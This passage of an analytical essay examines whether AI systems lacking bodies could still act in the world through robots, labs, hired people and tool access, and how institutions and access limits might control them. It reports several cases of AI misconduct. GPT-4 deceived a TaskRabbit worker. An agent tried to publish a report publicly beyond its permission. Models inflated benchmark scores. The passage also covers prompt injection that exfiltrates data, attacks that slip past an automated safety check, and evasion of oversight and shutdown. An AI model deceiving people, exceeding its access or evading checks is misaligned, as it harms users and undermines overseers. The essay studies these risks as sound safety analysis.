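In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so we should also worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies. Such systems could recruit human allies, operate robots remotely, and earn money through research and trading.

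The people on the other planet can't use their hands on Earth, so they are in the same position as the AI systems, yet few readers would call them harmless. This example is a better answer than the dictator because nobody on Earth has to recognise their authority. However, much of its force comes from their numbers and common purpose. One skilled person on another planet with an Internet connection would be about as dangerous as one skilled criminal in a foreign country.

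The comparison may also overstate how safe the AI systems would be, since they run on servers here, where we could cut the power as we couldn't on another planet. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he still expects that a large population of them would find a way around it, for instance by getting human allies to rent servers and property. He thinks a world with few AI systems might be even more dangerous, since one system could make many copies of itself with little competition for computers. His case therefore depends less on whether AI systems have bodies than on whether they could get computers that nobody else would switch off.

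### Robots

Language models have become much better at operating robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

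Success varied widely by task. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

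Real robots are a harder test because a simulation leaves out some of the friction, wear and awkward materials of a workplace. The robotics company XDOF has models operate two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

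A narrow job in a prepared place is easier for a robot. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. A humanoid robot running the model picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. A second model tracked the workflow. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the Chinese news site Ifeng notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If the 96% applies to each bracket and the errors are independent, the robot would sort 50 brackets without a mistake only 13% of the time.

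These figures may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In November the best system completed 43% of their tasks at least four times out of five, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. General language models now rank first and second on Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

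Language models have difficulty controlling robots partly because they react slowly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic estimated in *Claude plays robotics* (2026) that a model would have to send about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot upright by moving its joints directly. The models they tested managed one command every two and a half to five seconds, so the robot would fall before the next command arrived. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time to think, no model got a humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

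A model can partly avoid this problem by writing a program that reacts for it. The better models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. The models did better still when they steered a ready-made controller that handled the walking. How well a model controls a robot thus depends as much on the robot and the connection between them as on the model. Better models now exist, but an AI system using a robot would still benefit greatly from the work of the people who built the robot and wrote its software.

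### Machines already on a network

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the number of robots available to AI could grow suddenly. Until now, putting AI into a robot has taken deliberate engineering work for each type of machine. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Isola argues that a general model running in a data centre could operate many existing robots without new hardware. At most, the robots would need a software update to give the model access to their sensors and motors. Users would presumably have to grant permission, though he warns that hackers might exploit the connection. He also accepts that commands still arrive with a delay, and that such a system may be less reliable than one designed for the robot.

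Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog support his view that the connection has become easy. In August 2025, two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, had to connect to the dog's sensors and write programs to operate it. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with an older Claude model took 181 minutes and the team without one took 361. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 later did the same four tasks in less than ten minutes. It failed to make the dog fetch a beach ball, as the teams' programs had. A person also had to plug in the laptop and approve the model's commands.

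Tests with robots understate what an AI system could do through a network, because operating many machines takes no dexterity. A model that can't put a sock in a washing machine can still start one that is connected to the Internet. To warm up the wholesaler's cold store, the agent only has to send a higher temperature setting to the thermostat, which controls the compressor.

Remote attacks can have large physical effects. In December 2015, hackers working remotely cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The utilities' staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. An AI's lack of a body may therefore matter more after an attack than during it, because people on site can repair equipment and disconnect it from the attacker.

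### Laboratories

Automated laboratories also let a model act through machines that other people installed. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, from 2023, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and asked it to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction. Their system looked up the reactions, chose the quantities and wrote instructions for a robot that measures out liquids. People moved sample plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

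OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this on a much larger scale. In work they announced in February 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and used the results to plan the next ones. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, and GPT-5 cut it by 40% compared with the previous best method. The model made this discovery in the physical world without a body of its own, but Ginkgo's staff still prepared the chemicals, loaded them and supervised the equipment. The laboratory also belonged to a company that wanted the experiments to succeed, and its machines could not run an experiment faster than the chemistry allowed.

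### Hiring people

An AI system with money can pay people to do physical work for it. In a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test shows that a worker may not know who the employer is, but it is little evidence that GPT-4 could have managed a workforce, because the researchers gave the model its task and carried out parts of the process for it.

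Since then, people have built marketplaces for this purpose. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to run errands. It soon advertised a very large number of sign-ups, but signing up is free, so the figures show only that many people would consider such work. The number of jobs that agents pay for would be a better measure. When Reece Rogers, a reporter at *Wired*, offered his services there in its first weeks, he found little demand, and much of the work on offer was publicity for AI startups. The agents were probably passing on their owners' requests, as a taxi app does.

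Shops run by AI give better evidence, because the model has to make many decisions and the accounts show how they turned out. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account that it had made up.

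By December 2025, with newer models and better tools, the project's shops had mostly stopped making weekly losses and had spread to other cities. Anthropic partly credited stricter procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

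People stocked the shelves at the model's request, so lacking a body was not the main problem in any of these shops. The models lost money because they used poor judgement and gave in to persuasive customers. These models are now old, so their losses are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The more lasting lesson may be that it is easy to arrange for hired workers to do a simple, legal job.

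In 2026 Andon Labs also opened a shop on a San Francisco street, where an AI manager advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. People were willing to accept the jobs because Andon Labs was the legal employer, with a lease, a bank account and responsibility for the wages. An AI system acting against its owners would have to do without this support or find another company to provide it.

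### What borrowed hands can do

A person who agrees to help an AI may still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to do biology tasks with the Internet alone or with AI models as well. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference far from statistically significant.

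The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. For a standard test to find a significant difference, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish, or two and a half times the rate of the other group. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was significant either. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from AI, but not with AI turning most beginners into competent technicians.

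The models dated from mid-2025, and current ones would probably give better advice. But some of the difficulty has little to do with advice. A beginner's hands may shake, or she may not notice that a sample looks wrong and so never mention it to the model. Cameras could help with the second problem, because the model wouldn't have to rely on her description.

An AI system could also hire a trained technician instead of teaching a novice. This is the main limit on what we can conclude from the trial about AI in general, since a company that needs laboratory work done wouldn't recruit people at random either. But skilled people are scarcer and more expensive, and they are more likely to understand what they are making and to ask what it is for. This doesn't matter for a harmless job, but if the technician would refuse the job if she understood it, the AI system would have to deceive someone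 with the knowledge to see through the deception. It might divide the work among several people so that none of them saw the whole, but then it would have to coordinate them and find their mistakes from a distance.

### Persuasion and routine decisions

An AI system can also persuade people to act for it without pay. In the persuasion experiments, people had little to lose by following a model's advice, but the warehouse manager would face an awkward conversation with his boss, and might lose his job, if he threw out a good batch of food. He can also check the food himself by smelling it. Persuasion probably works best when the action requires little effort or risk from the person who takes it and its consequences fall on somebody else or appear only later.

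A system doesn't need to persuade people who routinely act on its decisions. Every day, millions of drivers follow routes chosen by navigation apps without asking for reasons. Such a system doesn't need to be intelligent. From 2016, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. It estimated their fortnightly incomes by averaging annual figures, which gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people on this basis, and took more than three years to concede in court that the method was unlawful.

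Robodebt had large effects but no power of its own, because officials chose the method, sent the demands and could have stopped at any time. An AI system whose decisions people follow is in a similar position at first, since people can stop following them. It could gain power if people kept following decisions that no longer served them, either because they hadn't noticed or because they had come to depend on the system.

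### Depending on people for upkeep

An AI system depends on people to supply its chips with electricity and cooling and to replace them when they fail. Some people conclude that an AI system would not turn against humanity as long as humans maintain its servers. This is one version of the argument from AI's lack of a body, which *Memetic Judo #2* tries to answer.

How long an AI system could run without maintenance staff depends on what breaks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed much manual work. So a data centre can run without people for a while by working around broken parts, but it can't make new ones, and it stops at once if its power or cooling fails and the backup runs out.

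In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examine several kinds of global catastrophe. They conclude that it would be extremely hard for an AI system to cause human extinction, though they can't rule it out. The system would need to have extinction as an objective, gain access to key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people to maintain it.

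The last requirement matters much less if an AI system's goal is to rule people rather than replace them. A dictator depends on farmers and electricians, and he usually makes them work for him. The people who maintain an AI system could refuse to, but only if they knew they had a reason to refuse and could act together. A technician replacing a fan in a data centre, for example, can't tell what the servers around her are computing.

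The dependence also doesn't protect people from a system that fails to take it into account. An agent might do serious damage by mistake, or pursue a goal that doesn't require it to survive for long. The argument that AI wouldn't harm the people it needs assumes that the system plans ahead, cares about continuing to run and judges its own needs correctly. The RAND requirement is more solid because it concerns what a system could do, regardless of what it wants.

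How long AI will need human maintenance depends partly on robots. Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will, within a year, complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Robots would then be useful in many more workplaces, but they would still be far from able to run everything a data centre relies on. Each task on such a test takes minutes, whereas replacing a large transformer at a power station requires a trained crew, heavy lifting equipment and a new transformer, which may take more than a year to arrive.

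## Tool access and what an AI is able to do

An AI system can't book a courier or warm up a cold store unless a person or machine carries out its requests. How much it can do depends on which requests they will act on, as well as on how capable it is. In practice, access is a set of actions, and it matters a great deal which ones are included, but Luuk's formula represents access as a single number between 0 and 1.

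### Access, capability and authority

Each action in a system's access is defined with its limits, so paying approved suppliers up to $5,000 is a different action from paying anyone any amount. Access also includes everything the system can do, even if nobody meant to allow it. If the wholesaler lets its agent run programs on a computer where somebody has saved the bank password, the agent has access to the whole bank account, even though the director would say it doesn't.

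Authority is what other people accept from a system, such as whether they treat its instructions as binding, and it is distinct from both access and capability. If the agent writes to the warehouse manager to cancel a delivery, sending the message requires access and writing it clearly requires capability. Whether the manager complies depends largely on whether the company has told him to follow the agent's instructions.

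An AI agent's authority can let it do things that its software settings don't show. For example, if a company's bank accepts emails from the agent as payment orders, the agent can make payments through its mailbox. To find out what the agent can do, the company therefore also has to know how others respond to it.

### A ladder of access

Suppose the wholesaler starts with a model that only answers questions, then adds one kind of access at a time.

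| What the model can do | What can go wrong | What people can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in text | A clerk gets bad advice | Everything, if the clerk notices before acting on it |
| Read the web and documents | It trusts a false page, or follows instructions that a stranger hid in one | The wrong answer, but not what the clerk did because of it |
| Run code | It deletes or corrupts records | Whatever the company has backed up |
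| Send messages | It sends a supplier the customer list | Very little, since nobody can make the supplier forget it |
| Spend money | It pays a forger | Whatever the bank can recall in time |
| Operate equipment | It lets the cold store warm up | The temperature, but not the spoiled food |

In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) gives an example of how the rungs combine. A company has an AI system summarise a client's document, which contains a hidden sentence telling the system to send the customer list to an outside address. The system treats the sentence as a legitimate order. The attack works only if the same system can read outside documents, see the customer list and send things out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it. Lee recommends that companies separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from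 permission to send. If the wholesaler's agent could only draft emails, a clerk would have a chance to ask why a supplier needed the customer list.

The ladder is only a rough guide to how much harm is possible. When Anthropic reviewed how people use its coding agent, it graded harm from 0 to 10, giving a lot of weight to whether it could be undone. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scored 10. A coding agent could do all three from the same rung. An agent that can run code may already be at the top of the ladder, because code can also send messages, make payments and switch on machines if the computer it runs on has the right connections.

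### Ashby's law

People who can't match a system's intelligence may still be able to reduce the number of things they have to respond to. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the mathematics of this and, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), called his result the law of requisite variety.

He presents it as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player causes a disturbance by choosing a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally the same good one every time.

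Suppose that no column contains the same outcome twice. If the regulator gives the same response to two disturbances, they lead to two different outcomes. Any one outcome can therefore cover at most one row for each column. With r rows and c columns, the number of different outcomes is at least

r / c.

If an AI system can cause 1,000 distinct disturbances and its overseer has 10 distinct responses, at least 100 outcomes remain. To reduce these to one, the overseer would need 1,000 responses and would have to know which to use each time. But if the company narrows the system's access so that it can cause only 20 disturbances, the same 10 responses can reduce the outcomes to 2. Narrowing access can therefore substitute for making the overseer as intelligent as the system. A more intelligent system may be better at picking the worst of the 20 disturbances, but it can't cause a 21st if the list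 is complete.

Ashby also measures variety in bits, which turns the law into a limit on how much an overseer can take in. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers keep him informed, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, compared with the enemy's ten million, so the general can follow less than 6% of what the enemy might do, however intelligent he is. A manager who has to read the logs of a hundred busy AI agents faces a similar limit.

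### What the law assumes

Ashby notes that no experiment or invention could overturn his law, because it is a theorem about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. For the same reason, we can't use the law to determine whether a particular AI system and its overseer fit the table. To fit, the overseer has to see each disturbance before responding, for example, which a director who learns on Monday about a payment made on Friday does not do. The law also covers only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. An overseer could reduce the possible outcomes to two, a late payment and bankruptcy, and be worse off than with a hundred harmless ones.

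The assumption that no outcome appears twice in a column is often false, and this usually helps the overseer. If the bank refuses every payment above $5,000, an attempt to pay out $6,000 and an attempt to pay out $6 million end the same way, even if the overseer does nothing. Ashby extends the law to cover this. If each outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to

r / (c × k).

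With 1,000 disturbances, 10 responses and k = 50, as few as 2 outcomes remain, the same number as after cutting the disturbances to 20.

Ashby compares this kind of protection to a tortoise's shell, which stops bites and blows without the tortoise having to tell them apart. He contrasts it with an unarmoured fencer, who must watch the opponent and parry every thrust. A bank's payment limit is like the shell, and a clerk who looks for suspicious payments is like the fencer. A fencer needs to be about as quick as the opponent, while a shell only needs to be hard enough, so fixed limits should hold up better than alert people against a more intelligent system.

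### Uses nobody listed

The obvious objection is that a clever system will find uses for a permitted action that nobody thought of. Sending an email is one action in the agent's settings, but an email can contain an invoice, a lie or a threat. With ten plausible choices for each word, the agent could write 10⁵⁰ different 50-word emails. The agent that broke into a GitHub maintainer's email started with little more than permission to post in public. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, which was presumably not what its permission to upload files was meant for. An automated check stopped it.

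Actions also combine over time. With 20 disturbances and 10 responses at every step, at least 2 outcomes remain possible after one step. If every sequence of disturbances can lead to a different outcome, at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 remain possible after ten steps. Similarly, a $5,000 limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from spending $500,000 over a hundred payments.

This objection is right that counting tools understates access, especially for a more capable system. Intelligence then matters again because it increases the number of disturbances, but how much it matters depends on the action. Email and code are open-ended, but an AI can find hardly any hidden uses for permission to pay a matched invoice once, in the exact amount, to a supplier on a list that only the director can change. Limits on where money and data can go should therefore hold up better against a clever system than limits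 on how many tools it has. However, companies often want an AI agent precisely for open-ended work such as writing and programming, which would lose most of its value if narrowed in this way.

### Knight Capital

A limit also has to be connected to something that enforces it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to stock exchanges, and it wasn't intelligent by any definition.

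The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A few days earlier, a technician had copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. Because of a later change, the old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

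Knight owned the machines and could have disconnected them. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't linked to the program sending the orders, so the orders continued. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was running. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this set off the old code on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

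Knight's trading program did great harm without any power, since it had no aims and nobody opposed it. It had direct access to the market and traded faster than people could follow. Intelligence would still have made a difference. The money the program lost went to whoever happened to be on the other side of its trades, whereas a capable thief with the same access would have made sure to collect it.

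When the SEC announced a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, who headed the unit that investigated the case, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned (SEC 2013). The same question is useful for an AI agent, because people can answer much of it by looking at what the agent has access to, without first settling how intelligent it is or what its goals are.

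### How much access people give AI agents

There is no full public account of how much access AI agents have. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented the agents then in use and found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used agents and records how much autonomy each has and how users can control it. According to its introduction, it was still unclear even which fields people use agents in.

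The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, on its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent works on the user's own computer, and until August 2026 it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch this off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026) showed that they did so more as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to a summary in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic interprets this as users gradually coming to trust the agent, though it adds that some may just have been setting up the product the way they liked.

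Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. As of June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. When the agent does ask, users approve 97% of its requests.

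Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking them. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one ordinary request with a command that looked clearly dangerous but did nothing if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may well do better. But real users also face long runs of harmless requests, and they probably become less likely to refuse too.

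People seem to be more careful when they have something larger to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A developer can have an opinion about a plan, but it is harder to care about each command when there are a hundred in an afternoon.

In August Anthropic therefore made an automated check the default for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In the experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with the check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This comparison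 is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task.

The check makes mistakes of its own. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and after Anthropic had strengthened it, it still missed 7% of them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row. If an agent did nothing but try such attacks, and each had an independent 7% chance, at least one of its first three would get through with probability

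1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20.

After three blocked actions, the decision goes to a person. In the experiment, people were much worse judges than the check, although someone who has just seen three blocked actions would presumably pay more attention. Anthropic warns that the attacks were far more malicious than ordinary use and that 7% isn't the error rate in practice.

In Ashby's comparison, the automated check is a fencer, because it protects the user only if it correctly identifies what the agent is doing. It therefore has to improve as agents do. Anthropic has also instructed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. This rule is closer to a shell, but it works only if the check detects the action. A computer with no outside connection would prevent such leaks without having to detect them.

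### Why usefulness pushes access up

People keep widening an agent's access, even when they know narrow access is safer, mostly because an agent with narrow access is less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who has to approve every action can't start a large task and walk away. Users can instead confine the agent to a closed environment, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that they then have to set up each new ability separately.

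Approval also takes more time as the amount of work grows. If the wholesaler's agent prepares 300 payments a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes ten hours, and the company gains little by using the agent. With the automated check, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Users at businesses that adopted the check complete about 25% more code changes. Early adopters may be more productive anyway, so the check may account for only part of the difference, but the figure still gives managers a reason to switch.

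The pressure to give an agent more access grows as the agent becomes more capable. Checking its work is clearly useful when it is often wrong, but a person who checks an agent that is right 99 times out of 100 rarely finds an error and soon stops reading carefully. A more capable agent may therefore gain access without trying to, because people find it convenient to give it more. For example, a director might raise an agent's payment limit after two good years. This is probably more common than deception or break-ins, which people usually imagine when they argue that a capable system can acquire everything else it needs.

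AI systems do not yet have as much access as they could, despite the pressure to expand it. Anthropic concluded in February that users allowed its models less freedom than the models could handle. But how much access makes sense depends not only on capability but also on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Some companies already give agents quite extensive access. In August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a service that lets AI agents trade on a customer's account. According to the OECD incident database entry *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service has no built-in limit on losses, and customers have to set their own.

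### The Binance theft

People can also exploit access that others have granted to an AI system. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes Binance's own report, which traces the theft back to June. By October the attackers had got into an employee's computer, and they used it together with one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.

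Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that people have worried for years about what hackers could do with AI, but in this attack the victim had the AI. He thinks nothing else about the attack was new, and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Binance has not made clear how much the tool contributed, so the attackers might have succeeded without it. Segal's point still holds, because the tool had access that the attackers wanted and they were able to use it.

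The theft also shows how little people may be able to reverse once money has moved. The first withdrawals took four minutes. Binance noticed them and began suspending withdrawals and freezing funds, but the attackers were still moving money nearly four hours after they started, as The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports. Part of the delay came from working out new procedures during the attack for cancelling the attackers' permissions. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, 45% of what the attackers took. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, but this doesn't recover the rest of the money.

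An AI tool that does exactly what its user asks is well aligned in the ordinary sense, but it will also obey a thief with a stolen login. A company therefore has to assume that anyone who can instruct an agent, or impersonate someone who can, has all of the agent's access. At the wholesaler, someone who got into the director's email could have the agent pay a false supplier $5,000 at a time. If the bank enforced a daily total and paid only suppliers on a list that the agent couldn't change, the thief would get very little. The bank could enforce both limits without knowing whether an order came from the director, the agent or a thief, or how clever any of them was.

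## How the less capable control the more capable through institutions

The bank can enforce the payment limit without being cleverer than the wholesaler's agent. It is an institution, a lasting arrangement of rules, offices and sanctions, like a court, a company or a regulator. People routinely use institutions to direct others who know more than they do. Patients can't judge most of what a surgeon does, few shareholders could run the company they own, and voters know less about tax law than the officials who draft it. Hinton's remark that nature offers few examples of the less capable controlling the more capable leaves out these cases.

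The cases show that people can direct someone whose work they don't understand. They are weaker evidence that people can direct someone more intelligent, because a surgeon and a patient differ mainly in what they know, and the patient may well be the more intelligent one. Patients also direct very little of the surgeon's work, though they decide whether to have the operation and can choose another surgeon. To tell whether such arrangements could control a much more capable AI system, we need to know why they work among people.

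### The economics of delegation

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has somewhat different aims and knows things the principal can't observe. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains. They assumed that some loss always remains, because removing all of it would cost more than it saved.

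Suppose the wholesaler's director hires an accountant who knows far more about tax than she does. She has several ways to keep him honest:

| Method | How the director uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pay tied to results | He gets a share of the tax he saves | He claims deductions that are illegal |
| Inspection | Someone rechecks a few of his returns | He knows which ones |
| Rivals | She asks another firm for its opinion | The two firms protect each other |
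| Reputation | His clients talk to one another | He starts again under a new name |
| Dismissal | She hires somebody else next year | Nobody else understands the books |
| Divided powers | He prepares payments and she signs them | She signs without reading |

With each method, the director judges something easier than tax law, such as whether two experts agree. Tying pay to results is the riskiest method when she can't measure what she wants, because the accountant then has a reason to raise the measured result instead. The models in Epoch AI's experiment similarly reran nearly identical training runs to raise their scores.

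### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker worked out how often someone has to inspect. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from whatever else they could do. The value they expect from an offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the gain, f is the penalty, p is the chance of conviction, and U is how much a given amount is worth to the offender.

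If the accountant gains 10 by cheating, the penalty is 100 and he values each unit equally, his expected gain is 10 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught. When p is 10%, this is zero, so cheating no longer pays. If he also has to return the gain when he is caught, he can expect to lose 1. The director therefore needs to check only about one case in ten, as long as a check always finds the cheating. Checking all 300 daily payments would take a clerk ten hours, but checking one in ten takes one hour.

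With a penalty of 1,000, she would need to check only one in a hundred. Becker thinks this saving helps explain why some countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. But he shows that for offenders who like risk, raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage.

If the penalty does not matter to the delegate, f is effectively zero. A delegate who keeps the gain even when caught can then expect 10 from cheating, however often the director inspects. One who loses the gain when caught can expect 10 × (1 − p), which is still positive unless inspection catches every case. Inspection would stop the cheating it found but would not deter any other cheating, so the clerk would again have to spend ten hours checking.

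A penalty also has to remain possible after the offence. An officer who stages a successful coup doesn't face a court martial. Similarly, if a plan's success would make it impossible to shut an AI system down, the threat of shutdown can deter the system only if the plan is likely to fail. Penalties therefore work better against offences like padding invoices than against takeovers.

### States and companies

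Bowkis (2025) argues in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* that people already control states and large companies, which are more capable than any individual. These institutions combine the skills and knowledge of many people and can do enormous damage, for example by starting a war, yet people have steered them mostly to human benefit. Bowkis adds that individuals have managed this only by getting a similarly powerful institution to reward or punish the dangerous one, as when the European Union regulates social media companies, and that this hasn't always worked.

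If he is right, the comparison doesn't support the idea that one person could control a superintelligence. It supports using capable systems to restrain each other, with people deciding what counts as good behaviour. It also matters how similar an AI system is to a company, and there are several differences:

- People make up companies and states, and those people want money, liberty and the respect of their neighbours. A judge who can't follow a company's software can still send its engineers to prison.
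- Companies act at human speed, through meetings, contracts and hiring, so a regulator has time to respond.
- A company can't copy its best employees overnight.
- Some companies and states escape control anyway.

Volkswagen escaped regulators' control for about six years. Starting with its 2009 models, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2014 a small team from West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable equipment while driving three diesel cars. Two of them, both Volkswagens, had far exceeded the limit. California's regulator asked for an explanation, and for more than a year Volkswagen gave false ones. In August 2015 an employee told the regulator the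 truth against supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison.

The university team could not have designed Volkswagen's engine, but it could measure the emissions. This supports Bowkis's view that overseers don't have to match the skill of what they oversee. But the regulator learned about the software from an employee who disobeyed orders, and a company run by copies of one model might have nobody who would do that. The inspection method also matters. Volkswagen could beat the official test because it knew what the test looked like, and AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

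Institutions were able to correct Volkswagen because several conditions held:

1. The sanctions mattered to those who faced them.
2. Some witnesses were independent of the company.
3. Rivals and overseers did not collude with it.
4. People had time to react before the harm became too great.
5. Everyone knew whose cars they were.

### Sanctions that matter

An AI system's operators can switch it off, retrain it or reduce its access. Whether these actions work as penalties depends on the system's goals. A system that values nothing beyond its current task loses little if its operators delete it afterwards.

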